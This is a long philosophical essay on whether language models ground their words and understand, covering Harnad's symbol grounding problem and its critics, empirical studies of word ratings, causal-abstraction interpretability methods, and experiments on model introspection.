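In 1990 Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, which asks how the symbols inside a machine could mean something to the machine itself, and not only to the people who interpret them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his example of a learner who knows no Chinese and has only a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every word she looks up is defined in more Chinese characters. She might learn which characters tend to follow which, but she would never learn that one of them stands for horses.

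*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) concludes that people must learn at least some words other than through definitions. Which words they need depends on how the dictionary's definitions loop back on one another. Suppose a tiny dictionary defines "good" as "not bad", "bad" as "not good", "hot" as "not cold", "cold" as "not hot", and "lukewarm" as "neither hot nor cold". A reader who knows none of these five words cannot learn any of them from the definitions. If experience has taught her "bad" and "cold", she can work out the other three. She also needs "not", "neither" and "nor", but Harnad thinks such words have rules of use and no referents, so the grounding problem does not arise for them.

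In general, the reader needs to know at least one word from every loop. She can then learn the remaining words in an order where each definition uses only words she already knows. Mathematicians call such a starting set a feedback vertex set, and Harnad calls a smallest one a MinSet. The tiny dictionary has four MinSets, since either word from each pair will do, and a real dictionary has a great many. In *Can ChatGPT Be Grounded Top-Down?*, a dialogue with ChatGPT on his blog, Harnad says about 1,000 words are enough to define all the others.

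People learn their first words through what he calls direct sensorimotor grounding. Someone learning which mushrooms are edible has to detect the features that distinguish them from poisonous ones, and shows she has learned by eating the right kind. In the 1990 account, as summarised in *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), the senses produce an analogue copy of the pattern an object makes on them, and the learner reduces this copy to the features that identify the object's category. The learner can then attach a name to the category.

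People can learn later words through indirect verbal grounding. A child who has learned "horse" and "stripes" directly can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", without seeing a zebra. Harnad adds that this works even if only the child's words are grounded, and not the teacher's. So he thinks a chatbot could teach a child what a zebra is, although the chatbot's own word "zebra" would still be connected only to other words.

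### Why models do well without grounding

Harnad believes that using words depends on sensing and acting. If he is right, it is puzzling that a program trained on text can converse so well. In *Language Writ Large*, he says that nobody can honestly deny being surprised by this, and he offers some "hunches" about regularities in language that may help a model once it has enough text.

Models depend on the grounding of the people who wrote their training text. Those people had learned about mushrooms and horses through their senses, and their descriptions preserve much of what they learned. The circularity of definitions may also help, perhaps because a program that relates every word to every other can always find more words to explain the ones it has used. Harnad also points out that producing and understanding language mirror each other, since anyone who can say that the cat is on the mat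 can also understand it.

Harnad also suspects that sentences partly resemble what they describe, which linguists call iconicity. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of "Veni, vidi, vici", where the order of the verbs matches the order of the events. Harnad thinks neural networks may also undergo something like human categorical perception, in which things in the same category come to seem more alike and things in different categories less alike. More tentatively, he mentions a conjecture by Chomsky about the laws of thought.

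These hypotheses still need testing, and not all of them support Harnad's position. If text preserves much of what people learned through their senses, and sentences share some of the world's structure, then a model trained on text may acquire internal states that carry information about the world. His opponents can ask why those states do not count as a connection between the model's words and the world.

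### Whether training could fix what a model refers to

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's words can be connected to the world under certain conditions. They distinguish five things that researchers call "grounding": a word's connection to the thing it refers to, to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to what another speaker takes it to mean, or to an entry in a database. They think only the first, which they call referential grounding, solves the problem of how a model's words could be about the world.

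They argue that Harnad's own solution falls short. It connects the word "horse" to a sensory representation of horses, but that representation is another internal state, and the solution doesn't explain why it is about horses. They imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does. A model that learned to predict such recordings from millions of people would connect words to sights, sounds and movements. Yet it would have no more direct contact with horses than a language model has, because it would learn only from records of other people's experience. Harnad can reply that his mushroom-picker deals with actual mushrooms and suffers if she gets them wrong.

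Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that a language model's words are not connected to the world merely because the relations among its representations match relations in the world. Researchers have found that these relations often do match. For example, after seeing the numerical codes for some colour words, GPT-3 did well at producing codes for colour words it had not been shown. But such matches are too easy to find to establish a connection. The relations among the four compass directions would be the same in a mirror image of the world, so they cannot by themselves determine which direction "east" refers to.

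To refer to something, a state must therefore also meet conditions like Dretske's. It must carry information about that thing through a causal chain, and learning or natural selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. This function makes mistakes possible. For instance, certain cells in the visual part of the brain have the function of detecting edges, so they misrepresent the scene when they fire without an edge there.

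The causal chain connecting a language model's words to the world runs through people. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with how most of us learned to talk about enriched uranium. We have never been near any, but we learned the word from others, in a chain that leads back to people who have handled the material.

The function is harder to find, because next-token prediction concerns only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière look for it in a later stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers, partly by how truthful they are, and developers adjust the model to produce answers that would rank highly. An answer's success now depends on facts outside the text. If the model says something false about uranium, it fails at a function that training gave it. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that this kind of additional training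 has become increasingly central to what models can do.

One weakness of the argument is that raters can reward only what they believe to be true. A model trained on their rankings might acquire the function of convincing people rather than describing the world. Some newer training methods avoid this by having a program check the answers, but they work best for mathematics and code, where reference to physical things matters least.

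Harnad's deeper objection is that a language model has no grounded words to start from. We can learn the word "uranium" through testimony because we already have other grounded words, such as "metal" and "heavy", to explain it with. This is ordinary indirect grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière would say that the model doesn't need any grounded words, as long as the chain leads back to someone who has dealt with uranium. They think reference depends on the history of a state, while Harnad thinks it depends on whether the speaker can pick out at least some of the things she talks about.

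*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) takes a position between these two. It calls a model's reference derivative because its grounding still comes from what people do in the world. But it holds that training can turn what the model inherits into stable structures that affect what it writes. Features that respond to particular things, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, are evidence of such structures.

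Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that their argument, even if correct, would not show that models understand anything. The cells that detect edges represent edges without understanding them. The argument would only remove one reason for denying that models understand.

The grounding objection is also stronger for some subjects than for others. In the joke about "syntax" and "parse", the word "syntax" refers to how text and code fit together, and a model processes both all the time. It would be harder to credit a model with understanding a joke about the smell of a wet dog.

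### Whether there is a problem to solve

Gubelmann (2024) argues in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* that language models do not face the symbol grounding problem. He traces it to computationalism, the theory Searle attacked, and maintains that the problem arises for natural language only if one assumes a questionable theory of meaning.

The alternative goes back to Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use. A chess bishop does not stand for anything, and someone who knows how to use it fully understands its meaning in the game. If words are like that, a speaker needs to master the norms for using them but does not need a separate link from each word to an object. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) attributes to Gubelmann the view that these norms leave traces in the training text and that a model can in principle learn them.

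*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) replies that following norms takes more than producing text that fits them. A speaker who takes part in a practice can give reasons, make commitments and be held responsible. On this account, people use language models within their practices, but the models do not take part, so the models circumvent the grounding problem instead of solving it. The paper adds that there is no need to credit a model with grounding if statistical pattern-matching explains its behaviour. But "statistical pattern-matching" is too broad a term to settle the matter, because it describes both a model that copies a familiar sentence and one that tracks the pieces on an Othello board.

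Gubelmann's view faces another difficulty even if meaning is use. People use the word "horse" in conversation, but also when they fetch a horse, saddle one or warn a child not to stand behind one. A model trained on text alone has learned only the verbal part of this practice. The case that it understands is therefore stronger for words like "promise", which people use mainly in talking, than for "horse" or "mushroom". ChatGPT wrote a reply to Gubelmann that appears on Harnad's blog, so the reply is a poor guide to how Harnad himself would answer.

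### How models rate and describe words

If sensory experience matters to what people know about a word, models trained on text should differ from people most when rating the sensory aspects of words. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* by comparing human and model ratings of about 4,400 words. People had already rated how pleasant or exciting each word was, how strongly they experienced what it refers to through each sense, and how much they used each part of the body in dealing with it. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models.

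They asked whether a model agreed with an individual person about as well as two people agreed with each other. They compared four models on each kind of rating.

| Kind of rating | Comparisons in which a model's agreement was not detectably lower |
|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor, such as pleasantness | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory, such as smell | 4 of 24 |
| Motor, such as use of the hands | 2 of 20 |

All six sensory and motor successes came from GPT-4, which had learned from images as well as text. Its advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest on the ratings most related to vision. This suggests that learning from images helped, although the two models differed in other ways. The weak results for movement may mean that bodily action is hard to learn without a body, or only that people seldom describe it in writing.

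The study gives good evidence that text preserves some kinds of human knowledge better than others, at least for models from 2023, but less direct evidence about grounding. The researchers asked the models how much they experienced a word through the senses and got replies that the models had no bodies, so they asked about human beings instead. A high score therefore shows that a model can describe human experience accurately. Training on text could be enough for that, and people blind from birth can judge colour words much as sighted people do.

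Xu and colleagues also doubt that human feedback changes much, because developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier version. If they are right, the training that Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on adds little to what a model learned from text. But even a small adjustment could give one of the model's internal states a new function.

Newer models do better when researchers ask for ratings, but their free associations still differ from people's. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". People often mention feelings and inner states, while the models gave more words that merely go together with the given word. For each word, the researchers counted how many answers were sensory, emotional, social or verbal. The best model's counts correlated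 with people's at only 0.37 on average, whereas the counts from two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Larger models were not reliably closer to people.

On a separate task, models rated words for colour, emotion and other qualities. The best correlation was 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people. The models therefore had much of the relevant information but did not use it as people do. Chlapanis and colleagues also found features inside two Gemma models whose activity correlated with human ratings, often at between 0.6 and 0.8. When they strengthened a feature related to social life, the share of social answers rose by 14.7%.

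These results are evidence against the idea that models and people process abstract words in the same way, but they do not show that the models' words refer to nothing. Two people who use the word "justice" are both talking about justice, even if one thinks of courts and laws and the other thinks of anger at a cheat.

### A grounding mechanism inside a network

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, looked for grounding in a network's internal computations. They trained small models on transcripts of adults talking with young children, which include notes about what was happening. They gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for its use in the notes and one for its use in speech, so the models started with no link between "book" in a note and "book" in speech.

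After training, the researchers gave the model a note that the child had asked for a new book, followed by the child's words "I love this". They measured how strongly the model expected the spoken word "book", and repeated the test with a toy in the note instead. If $v$ is the right word and $u$ a wrong one, the benefit of the matching note is

$$G(v)=\text{average of }\log\frac{P(v_{\text{speech}}\mid v_{\text{note}})}{P(v_{\text{speech}}\mid u_{\text{note}})}.$$

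A value above zero means the matching note makes the right word more likely. The benefit grew during training, and how often the two tokens had appeared near each other could not fully explain it.

The researchers traced the effect to a few attention heads in the middle layers, which carry information from the note to the place where the model predicts the next word. When they disabled these heads, about seven on average, the model's surprisal rose from 4.77 to 5.62. Surprisal is higher when the model gives the correct word a lower probability. Disabling the same number of other heads left surprisal almost unchanged at 4.76, so the heads they had identified help to cause the correct prediction.

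This mechanism is well supported, but in the transcript experiment it is not grounding in Harnad's sense. The notes are also text, so the model has learned to connect one symbol with another, as the reader of the Chinese dictionary does. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments can be seen as studies of symbol binding, or how symbols become connected to each other.

A further experiment came closer to connecting words with the world by replacing the notes with photographs, which a separate network converted into numbers. That network had learned from images alone, so it could not pass on anything learned from text. The language model again learned to give a word a higher probability when the photograph showed the object it names, and disabling the corresponding heads again made its predictions worse. Here a visual pattern helps to produce a name, which is part of what Harnad asked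 for in 1990. But because the model never acts on any of the objects, it has not learned what to do with a mushroom it can name.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that adding images is not enough to connect a model's words to the world. CLIP, a model that learned to match photographs with captions, connects one kind of representation to another, but in their view nothing in its training requires it to represent the world correctly. They think a text-only model trained with human feedback may be better able to refer to things than a model that processes images.

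### Models that see and act

Some robots that act on objects also use language models. On the blog page that also carries *Propositionality*, Harnad discusses a video of a robot from the company Figure that handled objects and conversed with the help of an OpenAI model. He calls it a toy and says that its words are still ungrounded. The robot was far from T3, since a person who can talk and handle objects can also cook lunch, bandage a cut and comfort a colleague. Harnad would change his mind if the robot could do the same "with anything it can talk about".

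That standard is hard to reconcile with what Harnad says about children. He holds that two-year-olds are already grounding their words, though they cannot do everything an adult can. If a child's word "cup" can be grounded before she can pass T3, a robot's failure to pass T3 does not show that its word is ungrounded. Harnad would answer that the child learned in the right order, categories first and then their names.

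In the dialogue about top-down grounding, Harnad quotes a colleague who doubted that this order is necessary. The colleague suggested that a chatbot could first learn how words relate to each other and later use cameras and a robot arm to connect the essential words to objects. Harnad replied that there are no ready-made objects for the words to attach to, because a learner has to discover categories by interacting with things. He said that until a robot has done that for a whole MinSet, a language model is as useless to it as "a bible to a baby". Afterwards the model could tutor the robot, but the robot would be doing the learning.

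Some evidence suggests that this view is too pessimistic. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe studies in which researchers connected models trained only on text with models trained only on images. A simple linear mapping was often enough to convert an image model's representations into input that a language model could use to write an accurate caption. The image model had to learn visual categories separately, as Harnad would insist. But even before the models were connected, the language model's knowledge of how words relate was in a form that fitted those categories.

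Connecting a language model to a robot does not always change the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, a system in which a language model divides a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps and a robot carries them out. Nobody trains the language model on whether the robot succeeds, so the robot's contact with apples does not help connect the model's word "apple" to them. Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast SayCan with a program that explored a virtual room, learned the names of unfamiliar objects there, and received rewards for picking up the right ones. But Harnad's argument against pure computation would still apply to that program, because a virtual room is itself a computation, and Searle could in principle carry out every step by hand. Applying Coelho Mollo and Millière's standard to other robots requires knowing whether the results of the robots' actions shaped the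 language model's training.

Harnad's claim that grounding cannot come from the top down could mean that nobody will ever turn a language model into a T3 robot. No robot has passed T3, so this prediction is untested. The claim could also mean that such a robot's words would be ungrounded even if it did pass, because it had learned them in the wrong order. But Harnad cannot consistently say this, because he writes on the same blog page that a robot able to do and say anything a human could, for a lifetime, would be grounded. He sets no condition on what it learned first.

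## Whether interpretability can show that two processes are the same

We can test whether a robot can do and say everything a human can without looking inside it. It is harder to show that a model reaches its answers by the same steps as a person, which defenders of the process-similarity view must do if they compare processes by their algorithms. They need to describe the person's steps and the model's steps at the same level of detail. They also need evidence that the model's answers depend on the steps they describe, since a model may contain information that it never uses.

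A researcher comparing a model with a person has to decide beforehand what would count as a match. Shah and colleagues call this a linking hypothesis, an assumption about which measurement of a model corresponds to which measurement of a person. For example, researchers often assume that people read a word more slowly if a model gives it a low probability. A close match under one linking hypothesis may disappear under another, so a researcher who chooses one after seeing the results can find a likeness too easily.

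### Swapping an intermediate result

The most developed causal test relies on *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if it correctly predicts the effects of altering parts of the network. The algorithm can be far simpler than the network because, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) explains, researchers ignore neurons that match no step of the algorithm, treat groups of neurons as single variables, and convert their continuous activity into discrete values.

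Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the idea with a network that adds three single-digit numbers. A person might add the first two and then add the third, which is (a + b) + c. Suppose the network does the same and stores a + b in a certain group of neurons. Researchers can test this in three runs:

1. They give the network 1, 2 and 3, and it answers 6.
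2. They give it 4, 5 and 6, and record the activity of the chosen neurons, which should stand for 4 + 5 = 9.
3. They give it 1, 2 and 3 again, but replace the activity of those neurons with the recording and let the network finish.

If the hypothesis is right, the network now adds 3 to 9 and outputs 12. This procedure is called an *interchange intervention*. An answer of 12 would show that the network has not simply switched from one sum to the other, because 12 is wrong for both.

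One success is not enough, though. A network that stored b + c in those neurons would also answer 12, because 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. If the second run used 4, 5 and 9 instead, (a + b) + c would still predict 12, but a + (b + c) would predict 15. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs. If $N_{L\leftarrow(a',b',c')}(a,b,c)$ is the network's answer to one sum after researchers replace the activity at location $L$ with activity from another, then

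$$N_{L\leftarrow(a',b',c')}(a,b,c)=(a'+b')+c.$$

The 1,000 possible inputs form a million ordered pairs, which a computer can easily check. A similar test can show where the network stores c.

With language, researchers can test only a sample of the possible swaps. They report the proportion for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) calls this proportion interchange intervention accuracy.

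Geiger and colleagues applied the method to two models that judged how pairs of logically complicated sentences, such as "every silly professor sells not every book", were related. The better model, based on a language model called BERT, scored 88%, and the other scored 46%. The researchers compared both with a procedure that works out how matching phrases are related and then combines the results. The better model partly followed this structure, while the other showed no sign of it.

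The test can also reveal a difference between processes that give the same answers. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that correctly computed the logical operation "and" but gave the wrong outputs after interchange interventions. One more training step, aimed at the interventions, made it match the algorithm every time. Without interventions, its answers were correct both before and after that step.

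### Many explanations of one small network

If an algorithm passes every interchange test, it fits the network, but a different algorithm may fit as well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computed XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, then whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true.

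The researchers ran every possible part of the network with the rest removed and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as simple logical operations, and found about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for places in the network where every interchange intervention would succeed. Both algorithms passed, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network.

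Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of successful mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one successful mapping.

Many of the conflicts between these explanations do not matter to the process-similarity view. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm and differ only in which neurons carry it out. But a model and a person could share an algorithm regardless of where the model stores its intermediate results. Running a circuit on its own also shows only that the circuit could do the task, not that the intact network relies on it. The more serious problem is that two different algorithms passed the interchange test. If one of them were the human algorithm, a researcher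 who tested only that one would report a match.

Preferring the simplest explanation never singled out one candidate in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that anyone should reject a completely different algorithm because it needs one more neuron. Networks trained to compute several logical operations at once had fewer possible explanations, at least up to four operations. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which do many things with the same neurons, but nobody can list all the possible explanations of a network that size.

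Researchers who only want to predict or control a network may not mind having several explanations of how it works, but anyone who wants to know whether it uses the same algorithm as humans has to choose between them.

### Mappings that do the computing themselves

In a large model, a partial sum may be spread over thousands of neurons. Researchers therefore train an *alignment map*, a function that converts the network's activations into a form in which one component stands for the partial sum. They swap that component, convert the result back and run the rest of the network. However, the map may be computing the partial sum rather than the network.

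*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be as complicated as researchers like, any algorithm for a task can be fitted to any network that performs the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, so the activations still contain all the information in the input, and that some pattern of activity in each layer leads to each possible output. A flexible enough map can use that information to compute what the algorithm would do next, then set the activations to ones that make the network give the corresponding answer.

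The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names occur and picks the right one. Sutter and colleagues tried to map it onto language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the larger models had learned the task. With a flexible map, they could align the algorithm with models of every size, though less accurately with the small trained ones. The algorithm fitted perfectly even when the models' parameters were random, so that they had learned nothing.

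A network with random parameters has no method for working out who received a mango, so the map must have supplied it.

Hilary Putnam and John Searle made a similar argument earlier, that almost any physical object can be interpreted as running any program. Searle's example was the wall behind him. He argued that some pattern in the movement of its molecules must correspond to the steps of a word processor. Interpreting the wall this way means pairing its states with the program's steps, which requires already knowing what the program does. A common reply is that a real computer would also have responded correctly to different input, whereas the pairing doesn't establish what the wall would have done. Interchange interventions seem to address this because they test what happens when someone changes the network, but Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough map can pass those tests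 too.

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate or stretch the space of activations but cannot perform complicated calculations on them. In the mango experiment, linear maps came close to a perfect match only when the model was fully trained, and they improved roughly in step with the model. We would expect this if they were finding something the model had learned. But models seem to store some information in forms that linear maps cannot separate, so researchers who allow only these maps may miss a real step. Researchers could instead prefer the simplest map that works, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh accuracy against complexity.

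Tests on new inputs are more convincing. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on some names and tested it on others, the map did badly. A map that captured a real step in the model's process should work for any name. Researchers can also repeat the whole search on a network with random parameters and discount any match that also appears there.

Linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B carries the one when it adds two-digit numbers. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 requires a carry, and 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If the model stores the carry somewhere, replacing its value in the first sum with its value from the second should change the answer from 91 to 81. Maps that only rotate the activations did not reliably produce this change, but a slightly more flexible linear map was much more successful.

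When they erased the two dimensions that this map had found, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model apparently did not need them. The map had linked two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes sums with a carry from sums without one and another that changes the answer by ten. With the same kind of map, the researchers could make another model appear to choose between "is" and "are" according to whether a sentence was about a man or a woman, although English verbs do not agree with gender. Erasing a component is therefore a useful check on a successful swap, although other parts of a model sometimes compensate for the loss.

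### How much researchers can see

Even a well-tested match covers only the part of a process that researchers have found. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models do and what anyone knows about how they do it may widen as models grow. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives figures for the 2024 study that found the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The study's largest sparse autoencoder had 34 million features. Claude itself interpreted them, and just under half seemed to have a recognisable meaning. Only slightly more than half of London's boroughs had their own feature.

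These gaps leave open whether Claude carries the one when it adds, but they do not undermine the finding that it adds along two paths. Researchers could look for another path by disabling the two known ones and checking whether Claude still got any answers right.

The human process is much harder to examine. Geiger and colleagues note that researchers can observe and change every part of a neural network. Nobody can record the brain activity a person uses to hold the sum of 4 and 5 in mind, then insert it while she adds 1, 2 and 3. Psychologists have to infer her steps from her response times, her mistakes and recordings of her brain.

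An interchange test therefore compares a model with a theory about people. In the example, (a + b) + c is only a guess about how a person might add. Someone adding 7, 8 and 3 might notice that 7 and 3 make 10 and start there. If the theory is wrong, a model that passes the test may not add the way people do.

### Comparing beliefs and goals

The philosopher David Chalmers proposes describing AI systems at a different level, in terms of beliefs and desires. People usually explain each other's behaviour this way, without knowing anything about the algorithms behind it. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes because each is an attitude towards a proposition, such as "it is hot outside". Chalmers uses the term *propositional interpretability* for the attempt to work out an AI system's attitudes from its internal mechanisms and behaviour.

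Chalmers's long-term goal is a "thought log" that lists a system's most important attitudes as it works. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and the resulting intention to make that move.

A list of active features would not be enough to show that two processes are the same. If a model's features for killing and for humans are both active, the model might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Similarly, the same features might be active whether a model has the belief that a war has begun or the goal of starting one.

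According to Chalmers, most theories hold that what an internal state represents depends on what information it carries, how the system uses it, or both. Current methods capture some of this. In one experiment, researchers located where the model GPT-J seemed to store the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and changed the city to Rome. The altered model then advised flying to Rome to see the tower. But when researchers gave it the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not answer "the Eiffel Tower", although someone who really believed the tower was in Rome would have. Probes can recover other facts, such as which country a character in a story lives in, but researchers must choose in advance what kinds of fact to look for.

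Comparing attitudes suits the process-constraint view better than comparing algorithms. A person and a model could both believe that the word "syntax" applies to code and to jokes, and both use that belief to explain the pun, even if they stored it differently. Chalmers considers the objection that what counts as a belief may depend on undiscovered facts about human psychology. He replies that this would make belief too human-centred, because it might exclude Martians who seem to believe things. He adds that if "belief" does turn out to be that narrow, researchers can define broader attitudes that do not depend on the human case.

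However, these broader attitudes are so undemanding that even a thermostat has them, since it represents the current temperature and has the goal of reaching another. A complete log of a model's attitudes in this sense would show what the model represents and aims at, but we would still have to decide which of them amount to understanding.

### Whether a mechanism can reveal a mental state

Cappelen and Dever, who credit language models with minds because of the models' behavior, doubt that interpretability can reveal mental states at all. They argue that a system can have a mental state even if researchers find no matching internal representation, and that finding one does not show that the system has the state.

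Cappelen and Dever imagine a speaker whose brain contains a module that stores the rules of grammar. When she talks, she usually remembers a sentence and changes a few words instead of using the module, which checks these shortcuts when her brain is less busy. Cappelen and Dever think she is following the rules of grammar, although a scan taken while she spoke would reveal only the shortcuts. They add that the module could even be outside her head, for example if a linguist corrected her when necessary. In the same way, a model might follow a rule of logic that nobody could find in its activations.

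This is a good reason to study how a mechanism developed as well as what it does at one moment. But the same reasoning makes it very easy for a system to count as following a rule. The programmers of Block's lookup machine made sure that every conversation in its table was sensible, so the machine would count as following the rules of sensible conversation. Cappelen and Dever would probably not welcome this result, since they accept that a system that has memorised its answers may not have reasoned its way to them.

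Their second claim is about how researchers label what they find. Researchers sometimes find the image that activates a neuron most strongly, see a dog's snout in it, and conclude that the network recognises dogs partly by their snouts. Cappelen and Dever object that the image is only an arrangement of pixels, and that the researchers supplied the label "snout". Similarly, they argue, if a pattern of neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever someone thought about Aristotle, nobody would conclude that the person was thinking about Argentina.

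The comparison works because the pattern's only connection to Argentina is its shape. It does not respond to news from Argentina, and she does not use it to answer questions about the country. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to text about the bridge and pictures of it, and can change what Claude writes, so there is more reason to think that it represents the bridge. Still, Cappelen and Dever are right that an experiment cannot show this without a theory of what makes something a representation. They accept that interpretability combined with philosophical argument might support conclusions about thought, which is close to what Chalmers recommends.

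### Noticing an inserted concept

Claude's explanation of how it had added two numbers did not match what researchers found inside it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a model's statements about itself ever depend on its internal states. In one experiment, he recorded Claude's activations for a text in capital letters and subtracted those for a comparison text, which left a pattern that represented capitals. He then added the pattern to the model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 said that it did, and that the thought seemed to be about loudness or shouting. It reported the thought before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the answer.

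Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed an injection about 20% of the time under suitable settings. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's released models claimed to notice one. The models' answers therefore seem to depend on their internal states, even though they usually miss the injection.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen detected an injection in 54% of its usable answers and Llama in 32%. Neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong one, its answer was "apple" in 75% of cases. They conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't identify what it is. Some of the reports of injections may also come from a general tendency to report strange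 experiences. At one of the settings where Qwen seemed best at detecting injections, it also reported in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands.

Lederman and Mahowald compare this with the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's influential 1977 account of human introspection. In this comparison, people and models both notice that something has happened and then invent an explanation. If this is right, models and people misreport their own processes in partly similar ways. But the similarity is rough, and they may have acquired it differently. In a later study that Lindsey advised, Macar and Li Yang found that the ability is absent after basic training and appears only during further training.

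Anthropic does not claim that these results show sentience. According to Axios' *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection* (2025), Lindsey avoids the term "self-awareness" because it sounds like science fiction.

Harnad discusses the same issue in *Doing and Feeling*, a dialogue with ChatGPT on his blog, although only ChatGPT's lines mention Anthropic's paper. He says that many mechanisms, from burglar alarms to language models, monitor and report their own internal states. He finds language models remarkable for how articulately they do it. In his view, a model that inspects itself without feeling anything is no more conscious than a burglar alarm.

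Harnad is right that monitoring a state is not the same as feeling it. But when he calls Claude's self-inspection "unfelt", he assumes that Claude feels nothing. The experiments cannot show that, and by Harnad's own reasoning only Claude could know whether it does.

The results matter more to someone who doesn't count feeling as part of understanding. A person who can tell that her thinking has gone wrong can correct it, but a model that notices an inserted thought one time in five would not be very good at this.

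### Which verdicts interpretability can support

Researchers can already rule out a lookup table for particular abilities. For example, a network that adds 1 + 2 + 3 in steps first computes the partial sum 3. If researchers replace it with 9, the partial sum from 4 + 5 + 6, the network should answer 12. A table with a separate entry for each problem contains no partial sums, so nothing taken from one entry could change the other answer to 12. If researchers can make this swap using a simple map that locates partial sums in the network, and the map works equally well on sums it was not trained on, the network is not just retrieving answers. This test doesn't require knowing how people add, but its result applies only to the ability tested, because the same model may recite other answers from memory.

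Researchers can also show that a model's process differs from a theory of the human one. To do so, they need evidence of a different mechanism, such as Claude's two paths for addition. Failing to find the human step is not enough, because they may have searched in the wrong place or used too simple a map between the model and the theory. People also use different methods, so a model that does not match the usual human method may match another person's.

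Interpretability can also give evidence that two processes are partly alike. Researchers have good evidence that Claude, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, identifies Texas before naming Austin, as a person might. The evidence for a shared step is strongest when researchers can match the step to the model's internal states with a simple mapping, and swapping those states changes the answer as predicted, even on unfamiliar inputs. Searching for the same kind of mapping in a random network should also fail, and erasing the step from the model should ruin its answers. Even then, the rest of the model's process may have little in common with the person's.

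No current method can show for certain that a model and a person use the same process. In a tiny network, researchers can test every pair of sums, but a rival algorithm might still pass the tests, and their account of the person's process would still be a theory. In a large model, they would also have to allow for mechanisms they had not found. A strict defender of the process-similarity view at the algorithmic level can therefore sometimes justify denying that a model understands, but she cannot yet justify saying that it does. She cannot show for certain which algorithm her neighbour uses either, and has to presume that similar brains work in similar ways. A defender of the process-constraint view does not need to compare the model with a person, but she has to say which mechanisms understanding requires.
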